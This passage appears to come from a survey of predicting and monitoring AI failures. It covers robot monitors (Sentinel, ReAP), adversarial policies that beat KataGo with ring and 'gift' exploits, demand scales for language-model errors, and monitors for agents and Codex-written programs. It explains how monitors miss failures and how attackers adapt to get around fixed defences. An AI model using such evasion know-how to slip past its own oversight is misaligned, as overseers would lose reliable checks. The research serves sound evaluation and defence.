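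The weighted method needed 750 driving episodes to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, compared with 11,000 for random testing. For the humanoid, it needed 15,000 episodes, compared with 510,000. These reductions are smaller than in the search because a search can end after one failure, whereas an estimate has to cover every kind of failure.

Better estimates also help developers choose which version of an agent to use. Among 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in training, random testing found no failures in 36, so it could not rank those 36. The weighted method selected a version more than three times as reliable as the one selected by random testing. Reliability did not improve steadily during training, so the last version was not a safe default.

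### When strong agents fail in new ways

The method assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related ways. In the simplest case,

f(x, θ) = g(x) × h(θ),

where g measures how difficult the situation is and h how fallible the agent is. Weak agents fail often enough to reveal g. An error in h does no harm. If f is four times too high everywhere, every √f doubles and so does m, which leaves both the weights and the order of the tracks unchanged.

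An error in g is more serious. Suppose one in 2,000 easy tracks has a bend that only the finished agent takes too fast, crashing every time. These crashes would raise the overall failure rate from 0.09% to about 0.135%. But the weaker agents handled the bend, so f is still 0.0001 there. The search would almost never test such a track, because nearly every batch of 1,000 contains hard tracks with a higher f. The rate estimate would probably miss it too, because its 1,000 tests on easy tracks would have a 61% chance of including no such bend. With 2,000 random tests, the chance would be 41%.

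Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate will often be too low when f is too low in places and tests are limited. They suggest also running random tests alongside the guided ones, and relying on the random tests' estimate if they find several failures. This at most doubles the number of episodes. For the humanoid, they also chose a predictor that gives higher failure probabilities to poses unlike any in its records.

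### Sentinel: two signs of trouble

Real robots are harder to test in bulk because each attempt takes time and often human effort, and a failure may damage something (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, *Physical AI*, 2026). Twelve numbers are also too few to describe a kitchen. Recent monitors therefore track the robot while it works instead of predicting the outcome from the starting condition alone.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes one such monitor, Sentinel, which Agia and his colleagues first published in 2024. Sentinel monitors a robot's *policy*, the learned program that turns camera images into movements. Its designers named two types of failure. In the first, the robot acts erratically, for example by switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right. In the second, it acts consistently but makes no progress, perhaps because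 it has stalled or is putting an object in the wrong place. Because these types describe how the robot behaves when it fails, the designers did not have to list the conditions that cause failure.

STAC, the detector for erratic behaviour, compares a policy's successive plans where they overlap. These policies repeatedly propose a sequence of movements, carry out the first few, take a new observation and propose a new sequence. If a policy plans 16 movements and carries out 8, the next plan also covers the remaining 8. A policy that is working well should propose much the same movements for those 8 both times.

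Comparing one old plan with one new plan could mislead, because the policy may choose at random between two good routes. STAC therefore samples many plans at each step and measures the statistical distance, D, between the old set and the new one over the movements they share. It adds up these distances as the run continues:

η = D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + …

STAC raises an alarm when η exceeds the 95th percentile of the totals from successful runs. It needs no examples of failure.

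To detect a lack of progress, Sentinel sends the video so far to a general vision-language model, such as GPT-4o, along with a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. The model then classifies the robot as failing or not. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is too slow to prevent a collision but acceptable for a robot that has stalled. GPT-4o also needs the video. In a simulated box-closing task, it classified every successful run as a failure when given only the latest image.

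In the same task, Agia tested the policy on boxes of unfamiliar sizes, and it still closed 41% of them. Three monitors that measured how unfamiliar the scene looked raised an alarm on all of those successes. The best version of STAC caught 99% of the failures and raised an alarm on only 7% of the successes. But in simulated tests where most failures were a lack of progress, STAC caught only 44%. Adding the vision-language model increased this to 93%, but also increased the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points.

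On a real robot that pushes a chair into place, Agia tested 10 failed and 10 successful runs.

| Detector | Failures caught | False alarms | Average detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 s |
| GPT-4o | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 s |
| Sentinel (both) | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 s |

Catching 10 failures out of 10 is compatible with a true recall of about 74%. The threshold is uncertain too, because it came from only 10 successful runs. Another successful run has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring higher than all of them, so 10 runs can't guarantee a false-alarm rate as low as 5%.

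Agia accepts that the two categories may not cover every failure. A robot that moves the chair smoothly and on time but scrapes a wall might not set off either detector. He also notes that Sentinel detects failures as they occur and does not aim to predict them.

### ReAP: checking a movement before the robot makes it

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor meant to give an earlier warning. One part recognises a failure already in progress, and another predicts where the robot's next movements will lead.

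The first part, the detector, condenses the current camera images into a list of 256 numbers and turns the list into a risk score between 0 and 1. It learns from complete runs that people have labelled only as successes or failures. Nobody marks the moment at which things went wrong. In a successful run, the target score is 0 throughout. In a failed run with T frames, the target at frame t is

y = t / (T − 1),

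with the first frame numbered 0, so it rises steadily from 0 to 1. This is a crude assumption, since a robot may drop a cup in an instant, but it avoids teaching the detector that the normal-looking start of a failed run is already a failure. In one simulated test, a detector whose target was 1 for every frame of a failed run raised its alarms much later.

The second part, the predictor, uses the detector's summary of the present and the movements the policy has just proposed to estimate what the summary will be after those movements, usually ten steps ahead. The detector's scoring function then rates the predicted summary. ReAP raises an alarm if either the present score or the predicted score crosses its own threshold. In one example, a gripper rotated too far while grasping, and only the predictor raised an alarm.

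Liu and colleagues tested whether the predictor used the proposed movements by replacing them with movements from another run of the same task. The predictor's performance fell clearly, so it was not relying on the camera images alone.

The two parts catch partly different failures. The table shows ReAP's results on two policies, OpenVLA and π₀, in the same simulated household tasks, at one setting of the thresholds. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts.

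| Policy | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged | Precision | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 62 of 75 | 21 of 75 | 75% | 1.5 |
| π₀ | 51 of 60 | 3 of 90 | 94% | 2.4 |

For OpenVLA, the predictor alone caught 17 of the failures and the detector alone caught 4. For π₀, the predictor alone caught 4 and the detector alone caught 9. ReAP's recall was similar for both policies, but its false-alarm rate was 28% for OpenVLA and only 3% for π₀.

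### Rankings that change with the task

Liu and colleagues then tested ReAP and six other detectors on a real robot with two arms. The tasks were folding a garment, stacking three dishes and putting four cubes into a container, with 40 test runs each. The main score combines accuracy with early warning:

score = ½ × (average share of a failed run that remains at the first alarm + share of successful runs with no alarm).

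A missed failure contributes 0 to the first average. A detector scores 0.5 if it never raises an alarm or always raises one immediately, and 0.75 if it catches every failure at the halfway point with no false alarms. The table shows five of the seven detectors.

| Detector | Basis of the alarm | Fold cloth | Stack plates | Pick cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAP | Present images and predicted results | 0.603 | 0.818 | 0.718 |
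| SAFE-MLP | The policy's internal values | 0.624 | 0.801 | 0.572 |
| FIPER | Unfamiliar scenes and uncertain movements | 0.508 | 0.671 | 0.668 |
| ACCEL | Uncertainty while generating movements | 0.584 | 0.407 | 0.452 |
| STAC | Inconsistent plans | 0.542 | 0.599 | 0.518 |

ReAP did best on plates and cubes, but SAFE-MLP beat it on cloth. FIPER came second on cubes but last of the seven on cloth, possibly because a garment seldom lies in the same shape twice, so an unfamiliar scene is weak evidence of failure. ACCEL was third on cloth and last on the other two tasks. STAC scored only a little above 0.5 on two of the tasks, although it had caught 8 of 10 failures with the chair. In this comparison, it ran without Sentinel's progress check and on a different policy.

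Some of these differences may be due to chance. If the cloth policy succeeded at its usual rate of 60%, the test included 24 successful runs. One more false alarm among them would lower a detector's score by 1/48, or 0.021, which is the whole gap between SAFE-MLP and ReAP. FIPER's move from last to second is harder to attribute to chance. A team with a new task would therefore have to test several detectors on it instead of choosing the winner from someone else's comparison.

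### New tasks and new policies

A monitor trained on failures from some tasks may miss failures in a new one. Liu and colleagues trained ReAP on seven of the ten simulated tasks, set its thresholds on successful runs of the other three, and tested it with OpenVLA on those three. It scored 0.568, compared with 0.701 when trained on all ten. It still had the highest average of the six detectors in that test, but its lead was much smaller than the variation between repeated trials.

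The monitor transferred better to a new policy, which bears on the assumption behind the 2018 method. OpenVLA succeeded in 54% of its runs and π₀ in 80%. A monitor trained on OpenVLA's runs scored 0.746 on π₀, slightly below the 0.780 of a monitor trained on π₀ itself. The drop was larger in the other direction, where a monitor trained on π₀ scored 0.629 on OpenVLA, compared with 0.701 for one trained on OpenVLA. Weak and strong policies evidently share some failures. However, the test covered only one pair of policies, and the prediction horizon was ten steps for π₀ but one for OpenVLA.

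The question will matter more as robots improve. The policies in the real-robot tests failed in 25% to 50% of runs, so a few dozen runs supplied enough failures for training on two of the tasks, and the cloth monitor used 200. A robot that failed once in 110,000 attempts would need another source of examples, such as its own earlier versions. *RoboMonitor* (2026) addresses the related shortage of labels. Its monitor first learns how scenes change as the robot moves, using unlabelled runs, and then learns to recognise failure, completion and the current phase of the task from a smaller labelled set. Sentinel uses no failure examples but relies on its designers' two categories.

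In Liu and colleagues' real-robot tests, an alarm did not change what the robot did, so they could compare all seven detectors on identical runs. But the scores don't show whether stopping or replanning would have saved the task. *RESCUE* (2026) tests this by restoring a robot and its policy to a saved state and measuring whether a given intervention can still recover the task. It compares interventions by the cost of completing the task, so an accurate alarm counts for little if the fallback can't use it to help.

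## Go programs: a known weakness and an opponent who adapts

Most of the failures described so far were accidental, but an opponent in Go looks for them deliberately. In 2022, researchers found that KataGo, the strongest public Go program, badly misjudged one shape. People can see this shape at a glance, so it is a natural subject for a hand-written rule.

### Stones, liberties and rings

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a *group*, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. A lone stone in the middle has four liberties, so capturing it takes four opposing stones. A group that encloses two separate empty points is safe, because the opponent would have to fill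 both at once. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

Most groups branch like a tree, but a *cyclic group* forms a closed ring, usually around some of the opponent's stones. It is captured like any other group when it has no liberties left. Cyclic groups are rare in normal play.

### How a weak player beat KataGo

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. It chooses each move by combining a neural network's evaluations with a search through possible continuations. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches.

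In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check which move the copy's network favoured in any position. The first version won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It did so by getting KataGo to pass too early, since a game ends when both players pass. The researchers then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the repaired program. A new attacker trained against the repaired program learned to exploit rings of stones.

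The table shows how the new attacker did against KataGo without the passing rule.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and at 10 million visits it needs over an hour per move on a good home computer. The attacker plays badly. A Go novice on the research team beat it, and it ranked at novice level on a public server.

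In a typical game, the attacker makes poor moves from the start and builds a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds this group with a ring, and the attacker slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture, so a monitor that looked for low confidence would have raised no alarm.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and used the same trick without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program, the strongest available on the server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other players have since beaten programs from several other teams in the same way.

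### What Go players contributed

Players already knew some of KataGo's weak spots, and the program included hand-written remedies for them. For example, it calculates the outcome of *ladders*, long chases across the board that neural networks often misread, and feeds the result to its network. But although KataGo had been public since 2019, Wang and colleagues did not know about its weakness with rings until their attacker exploited it. People worked out what the failures had in common only after the search had found them.

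Experts could also tell when KataGo was in danger. In one game, KataGo could have saved its ring until the attacker played move 189, and a player with only a few months' experience might have found the saving move. KataGo played on for 109 more moves with no chance of recovering.

David Wu, KataGo's main developer, suggested that the network passes information around the ring without tracking where it has already been. It would then count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe. The researchers tested whether the ring itself mattered by swapping one or two stones to break it. The change hardly affected the score, the safety of any group or the best next move, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. The ring therefore helps cause the error.

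Wu also spent several hours adding training positions by hand, including versions of the same group with different numbers of liberties, so that the network could learn when a ring is in danger. From December 2022, about 0.08% of KataGo's training games involved such positions.

### What a rule for rings would check

A program can use a simple test to detect whether a group forms a ring. It starts from an opposing stone and moves from point to point, diagonally if necessary, without stepping on any of the group's stones. If it cannot reach the edge of the board, the group encloses that stone. A useful rule would also count the ring's liberties and check whether the ring has two safe spaces or can connect to another group.

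A ring alone does not mean that KataGo has made a mistake. Wang and colleagues examined ten games that KataGo won against the attacker, and every one contained a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In six, KataGo broke through the encirclement, and in the other four the attacker missed its chance to capture. A rule that flagged every ring would therefore flag both wins and losses in games against this attacker, so its lift would be about 1. Its precision would be around 96%, but only because KataGo lost about 96% of the games anyway. In ordinary games, many rings may be safe.

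The simple test would also miss some dangerous shapes. The network probably also misjudges a ring with one stone missing. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes a later attack on rings that contain "bamboo joints", facing pairs of stones with a gap that the opponent can't cut in one move. Players treat such stones as connected, but a program that checks only for touching stones would not find a ring.

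One fallback is to search longer whenever the rule flags a position, but this does not always correct the mistake. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing move after 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. The attacker in those games had trained only against modest amounts of search. A later version set deeper traps, in which the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after the decisive mistake, up from 6.4. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

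### Three attempts to remove the weakness

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) tested three defences that change KataGo's network instead of adding a monitor. The first was Wu's training on hand-built positions. The second was repeated adversarial training, in which a defender and an attacker took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods layer by layer, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

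The researchers then trained new attackers against each defence. The table compares these with existing attackers. For repeated training, the existing attackers are the ones the defender had trained against. For the other two defences, the only existing attacker is the original ring attacker.

| Defence | Existing attacker's win rate | New attacker's win rate | Defender's visits against the new attacker |
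|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built positions (December 2023) | 0% | 65% | 4,096 |
| Repeated adversarial training | Low single digits | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% | 65,536 |

Wu kept adding positions as new attacks appeared. In February 2024 he added some from the attacker with a 65% win rate, after which its win rate fell to 3% against the May 2024 network. Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker, which won 56% of its games against that network at 65,536 visits. They did not test the larger KataGo networks that began to appear in May 2024.

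All the new attackers in the table still used rings. These attacks look similar to people, but a network that had learned to resist one could still lose to the next. A hand-written test has an advantage because it detects a closed ring of any size anywhere on the board.

However, the December 2023 network also had a weakness that involved no ring, so a rule about rings would not have covered it. In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason and then needs to capture one back. But the rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier position, so one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks such forbidden moves. The attacker won 91% of its games when KataGo used 512 visits.

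The transformer result suggests that convolutional networks are not the main cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues also cite a network that combines the two designs, which other researchers found more robust but still vulnerable to rings. They now suspect self-play training, because a program that plays only copies of itself seldom faces an opponent that can exploit its weaknesses.

### Why past recall does not carry over

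An opponent can study the rule and look for failures it doesn't cover. Road conditions such as fog may change, but not in response to the rule or to weaknesses in a car's monitor.

Suppose that weakness i comes up in a share wᵢ of ordinary games, that the program loses a share pᵢ of those games, and that the rule catches a share rᵢ of the losses. If the fallback saves every game the rule catches, the remaining loss rate is

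w₁p₁(1 − r₁) + w₂p₂(1 − r₂) + …

An opponent who can bring about any of these weaknesses at will simply chooses the one with the largest value of

pᵢ(1 − rᵢ).

How often the weakness comes up in ordinary play no longer matters.

If a million ordinary games include 1,000 with a dangerous ring and 10 with a gift position, and the program loses 90% of each kind, it loses 900 games to rings and 9 to gifts. If the rule catches 99% of the ring losses and none of the gift losses, its recall is 891/909, or about 98%, and it misses only 18 losses. An opponent who can force the gift position in every game still wins 90% of the time, and the rule's recall against that opponent is zero.

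A random audit would probably miss the problem. In this example, an audit of 1,000 ordinary games has only about a 1% chance of including a gift position. The audit's statistical bound also assumes that the mix of inputs stays the same, but the opponent changes it.

The passing rule is a real example of this. It stopped every attempt by the first attacker, so its recall on the known failures was 100%. The next attacker avoided the rule and was far more dangerous than the first, which had worked only when KataGo searched very little or not at all.

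Attackers have also adapted to new defences outside Go. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), AI coding agents wrote attacks and defences for a simulated self-driving car and a simulated walking robot over eight rounds. In the fifth and sixth rounds of the walking test, the attackers shifted towards targeting the new defence. The experiment had only one run for each machine, so it doesn't show how often this happens. A Go opponent could target a rule about rings too. If every alarm triggered a longer search, the opponent could build harmless rings to use up KataGo's time.

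### What the rule can still do

*Position* (2025), a paper on the security of machine-learning models, argues that an attacker needs to find only one undefended route. But a rule that closes a known route still stops anyone who only copies a published attack, and may make the next attack harder to find. *Beyond the Board*, an article on the same Go research, reports that new attacks on the defended programs took more computing power than attacks on the original KataGo.

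The size of that increase is uncertain. The original ring attacker took about 2,200 GPU-days to train, where one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day. Wang and colleagues roughly estimated that an attacker would need about 10,000 GPU-days to win 90% of its games against the retrained network of May 2023 at 4,096 visits. But the attacker that beat the May 2024 network started from an existing ring attacker and needed only 293 more GPU-days.

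New attacks can also be weaker than the ones they replace. One attacker trained against the nine-round defender won 81% of its games when the defender used 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. The gift attack also became less effective as KataGo searched more. Preventing ring attacks might therefore leave only attacks that extra search can stop, although these experiments did not test a ring rule with a fallback.

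Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power. In their nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders. They suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust, but nobody knows how many attacks that would take. A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* says that KataGo may have one or two bugs that further training could fix, or there may always be another exploit to find.

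Tseng and colleagues therefore also measure robustness by how much computing power it takes to train a winning attacker. Testers could measure a monitor the same way. They would switch on the ring rule and its fallback, train a new attacker against the whole system, and record how much computing power the training took and how often the attacker won. Like the learned failure predictor for simulated cars, this attacker searches for failures, but it can also find kinds that don't appear in any earlier record.

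## Language models and agents: difficulty scales and self-written checks

KataGo only plays Go, so players can describe the positions in which it fails. A language model does many kinds of task, and a feature associated with errors in chemistry questions may be irrelevant to translating a letter. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, therefore describe each question by the abilities it demands, on scales that apply to any task. They use the scales to estimate, before a model answers, whether it will fail. The figures below come from their March 2025 preprint. The study has since appeared in *Nature*, according to Microsoft's *ADeLe*.

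### Scoring what a question demands

Eleven of the 18 scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and working out what other people believe, and five cover branches of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it involves (volume), both of which can make it harder without requiring more ability. Unusualness matters because a model may have memorised the answer to a common question. Volume matters because each step is another chance to make a mistake. A model that gets each simple addition right 95% of the time has only a 60% chance of getting ten equally simple ones all right. A separate number from 0 to 100 records how hard the answer is to guess, since guessing is easier on multiple-choice questions.

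Each scale has a written rubric that describes the levels from 0 to "5 or above" and gives three example questions for each level. In a well-known psychological test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. This question might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Experts wrote the rubrics, but a language model applies them. It rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on all 18 scales, and Zhou and colleagues compared its ratings with human ratings.

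To measure a model's ability on one scale, they plot its success rate against the level of demand and fit an S-shaped curve. In its usual form, this is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(l − a))),

where l is the level, a is the ability and k is the steepness. The model succeeds half the time when l equals a. If a is 4 and k is 1.5, it succeeds 95% of the time at level 2 and 18% of the time at level 5. For each level, the researchers count only questions whose other demands are no higher, so that a failure in arithmetic doesn't lower the score for, say, verbal comprehension.

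People can read the resulting profile. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 will probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the second demand exceeds the second ability.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, for each of 15 language models. Each forest uses a question's 18 demand levels and guessing score to estimate the probability that the model will answer correctly. They compared these forests with two predictors that learn from the question's text: a random forest that uses word embeddings, and a language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, that they trained further for this task.

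The table gives each predictor's AUC for ranking questions the model gets right above those it gets wrong. The averages give more weight to the more accurate models.

| Test questions | Demand scales | Embeddings | Retrained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| From new tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

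On familiar tasks, the scales predicted no better than the retrained language model, but the forest took 4 seconds to train, while the language model took 300 hours on a graphics processor. On new benchmarks, the scales had a clear advantage, and the embeddings did slightly worse than guessing. Evidently, wording that accompanies errors in one set of questions may not accompany them in another.

The predicted probabilities were also close to the real success rates. The average gap was about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks, where the retrained language model's gap was 12. This accuracy matters when turning the predictions into a rule. OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, failed on 15.7% of the questions. If the probabilities are right, questions with a predicted 50% chance of failure have a lift of 0.5/0.157, or about 3.2.

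A predictor that gave o1 an 84.3% chance of success on every question would be right on average but could not tell an easy question from a hard one. On new benchmarks, the AUC fell from 0.853 to 0.710 for o1, but only from 0.882 to 0.826 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker results partly to a shortage of very hard questions, because the best models still often succeed at level 5. This shortage gets worse as models improve.

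According to *Scales++* (2025), which reuses 16 of the scales, GPT-4o does the rating. GPT-4o is also one of the 15 models, which raises another concern, because a rater might underrate the demands that it fails to meet itself. On familiar tasks, the scales predicted GPT-4o's results better than any other model's. However, the two text-based predictors, which use no ratings, also did best on GPT-4o, so its results may simply be easier to predict.

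### A state machine that detects repetition

Few of the questions that Zhou and colleagues used require a model to act over many steps. A language-model *agent* does this by calling tools such as a search engine or a text editor, reading the results and deciding what to do next. A monitor can then use what the agent has done so far as well as the original task.

In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) turn records of past runs into a small state machine. They first label each message with an activity, such as "search" or "edit". The labelling rules differ between datasets and require knowledge of each field. The software then creates one state for each activity, plus a starting state, and links two states if one activity directly followed the other in the records. In the sequence "search, edit, search, execute", both searches become the same state,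 so the path forms a loop. Across twelve datasets, the machines had 7 to 43 states.

The links also show which steps are unusual. If activity a followed state q in C of the n recorded steps from q, and there are A possible activities, the estimated probability is

P(a | q) = (C + 1) / (n + A).

Suppose there are 10 activities and "execute" followed "edit" in 60 of 90 cases. Adding one to each activity's count gives "execute" a probability of 61/100 and an activity that never followed "edit" a probability of 1/100. On finished runs, a classifier that combines such probabilities with other details of each state predicted failures of SWE-agent, which repairs software, with an AUC of 0.80.

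The live monitor is much simpler. It mainly uses the *cycle rate*, roughly the share of steps that return to a state already visited. An agent that has visited 8 different states in 40 steps has a cycle rate of 32/40, or 0.8. For SWE-agent, the limit is 0.778. The monitor also sets a threshold on the number of different states and raises an alarm if the agent stays in one state for five steps. The software learns the limits from earlier runs.

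In the table, the last column and most of the failure rates follow from the published figures.

| Task | Runs that fail | Precision | Recall | Lift | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair (SWE-agent) | 84% | 85.9% | 95.5% | 1.02 | 84% |
| Airline customer service | 60% | 76.0% | 79.2% | 1.27 | 37% |
| Retail customer service | 33% | 31.0% | 60.0% | 0.95 | 65% |
| Synthetic software tasks (SWE-smith) | 16% | 16.0% | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |

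### When most runs fail anyway

The monitor's precision of 85.9% is only slightly higher than the 84.3% failure rate of the SWE-agent runs. Of every 1,000 runs, 843 fail, and the monitor flags about 937, of which 805 are failures and 132 are successes. Flagging every run would give almost the same precision, catch every failure, and raise the F1 score from 0.904 to 0.914.

Stopping the agent whenever the monitor raised an alarm would save a lot of computing, because the alarm typically comes about a third of the way through a run. But only about 25 of the 157 successful runs would finish.

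Lift can mislead here too, because with a failure rate of 84.3% it can't exceed 1/0.843, or 1.19. The share of successful runs that a monitor flags is easier to interpret. When Cho and colleagues used the cycle rate alone and raised its limit to 0.917, precision was 95.6% and recall 38.9%. Lift was only 1.13, but the monitor flagged about 10% of the successful runs instead of 84%. A monitor like this could be useful, especially if it alerted a person instead of stopping the agent.

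Precision on the retail tasks was only 31.0%, but most of the difference from SWE-agent arises because the retail runs failed less often. The lift of 0.95 is a more serious problem, because an operator would find more failures by choosing runs at random.

Repetition, too, is a sign of trouble only on some tasks. Failed SWE-agent runs contained an average of 54.8 loops, compared with 25.3 in successful ones. On the retail tasks, the averages were almost equal, at 21.0 and 20.3. On WebArena, a collection of web-browsing tasks, successful runs averaged more loops than failed ones (9.9 compared with 6.4). Cho and colleagues suggest that these loops reflect useful exploration. Someone comparing products has to keep returning to the list, whereas repeated edits to the same file may mean that a programmer is stuck.

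### Programs that carry their own checks

An agent can also write a program that does the task without calling a language model at each step. The program is fast, but no model checks for failures as it runs. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, asked whether agents can supply their own monitors for such programs.

Their main experiments used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which ran each program, studied its failures and revised it. In some versions of the experiment, Codex was also instructed to write down what each rule in the program relied on and to add a check for that assumption. At every step, a check can confirm the assumption, contradict it or do neither. The program raises an alarm once an assumption has been contradicted at least three times in an episode and more often than it has been confirmed.

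In the arcade game Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers. Cao and colleagues took 40 finished programs and ran each under 25 changes to the game, such as divers that move differently. One program under one change is a *unit*, and it plays ten episodes. A unit fails if

average score in the changed game < ½ × average score in the original game.

Of the 1,000 units, 295 failed and 705 kept working. Only 20 of the programs had checks, so those checks can be judged on 168 failing and 332 working units. A unit counts as flagged if a monitor raises an alarm in at least half of the unit's episodes.

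| Monitor | Failing units flagged | Working units flagged | Alarms in the unchanged game | Precision | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program's own checks | 48% | 23% | 21% of episodes | 51% | 1.5 |
| General monitor | 97% | 73% | 3% | 36% | 1.2 |
| Monitor written on request | 75% | 8% | 1% | 80% | 2.7 |
| Outcome rule | 93% | 11% | 5% | 82% | 2.4 |

The first and last rows cover the 20 programs with checks, and the other two cover all 40. Precision and lift apply only to this mix of changed games, which the researchers chose in order to cause failures.

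The general monitor records the normal range of many statistics, such as how often each kind of object appears, over 20 ordinary episodes. It raises an alarm when a statistic leaves its range. It therefore detects unfamiliar conditions and, like other such detectors, can raise false alarms, because a program often copes with an unfamiliar game.

For the monitor on request, the researchers asked the agent to write a monitor after it had finished the program. The outcome rule raises an alarm when the number of rescues in an episode falls below half the program's average, which is the only thing the rule has to learn. This is nearly the definition of failure, so the rule's success is not surprising, but the program's own checks still did much worse.

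### A correct check that misses the failure

One Codex program contained the check "Overlapping a visible diver adds one carried diver while below capacity." This rule is true, and the program tests it whenever the submarine touches a diver. When the researchers changed the game so that nearby divers swam away, the submarine never touched one, so the check never produced a result. Rescues fell from 3.6 per episode to none, but the program raised no alarm in any of the ten episodes. The general monitor raised an alarm in all ten, because the number of divers on board had stopped changing.

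Cao and colleagues repeated the test in four other settings. Kangaroo is another arcade game, and Craftax is a survival game. In the autoscaling task, the program adds and removes computers to keep an online service running well. In AppWorld, it compiles a daily report from simulated apps. The table covers Codex programs with checks.

| Task | Failures | Missed by own checks | Missed by general monitor | Missed by outcome rule |
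|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 168 | 52% | 5% | 7% |
| Kangaroo | 22 | 55% | 18% | 9% |
| Autoscaling | 25 | 64% | 0% | 8% |
| AppWorld | 28 | 89% | 61% | Not available |
| Craftax | 8 | 0% | 0% | 25% |

The outcome rule can't be used in AppWorld because the program can't check whether its report is correct. In Craftax, the general monitor also raised an alarm on 68% of unchanged days, so its perfect recall means little. Several of these results rest on only a few programs and changes. When the researchers pooled all the programs written under the standard instructions, the 95% interval for the share missed in Kangaroo ran from 8% to 100%. AppWorld was the only environment where the whole interval was above one half.

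Codex repaired most of the missed failures when the researchers called it back without saying what had changed. It fixed 69 of the 77 failures that had raised no alarm in a further Seaquest test, all 37 in autoscaling and all 55 in AppWorld. These counts include programs that had no checks at all.

The researchers then replayed 61 ten-day Seaquest deployments in which the game changed before day 4 and the program failed, allowing one repair session in each. With no repair, the program achieved 35% of its normal total. Its own checks raised this to 46% by calling Codex back, and the general monitor raised it to 81%. Replacing Codex with a perfect repairer would have added only one percentage point to the 46%. The checks never called Codex in 22 deployments, and in 24 they used up the session before the game changed.

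Needless calls to Codex also count against a monitor. In autoscaling, the general monitor called Codex in 83% of changed deployments, whether or not the program was failing, while the program's own checks called it in 42%. The general monitor was still the better choice unless each call cost more than 3.7 days of normal work.

### Why the checks missed so much

Cao and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to what the checks cover. When they kept the Seaquest programs fixed and added tests on 32 randomly chosen statistics from the records, the share of failures missed fell from 52% to 4%. Adding tests on a few statistics unrelated to the change left it at 50%. Adjusting the number of contradictions needed for an alarm did not produce a usable monitor, because contradictions also occurred in normal play.

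A better method was to count how often each check was confirmed. In the example with the fleeing divers, that count falls to zero. An alarm based on the normal ranges of both confirmations and contradictions missed 15% of the Seaquest failures and raised a false alarm in 4% of unchanged episodes. The researchers chose the alarm's settings on the same data, but with the same settings, it missed 11% to 20% of failures for other groups of Codex programs.

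The instructions also mattered. The standard Seaquest instructions did not mention that the program would later run alone. Cao and colleagues added a paragraph explaining that only an alarm could call the agent back for repairs. In new programs written with this paragraph, the share of missed failures fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld. They had predicted in writing that Codex would still miss many failures, but report that this was wrong.

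All 16 new Seaquest programs included a deadline for making progress, such as a limit on the time between deliveries of rescued divers. None of the programs written under the standard instructions had one. Without these deadlines, the new programs would have missed 70% of failures, so their other checks were no better than before. The same paragraph helped three openly available models only a little in AppWorld, where they still missed between 84% and 100% of failures.

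Asking for more checks without explaining their purpose did not work. When the researchers told Codex to record every kind of object and the range of every number, its monitors caught every failure but also raised an alarm in 99.8% of unchanged episodes.

### Testing knowledge that a model wrote down

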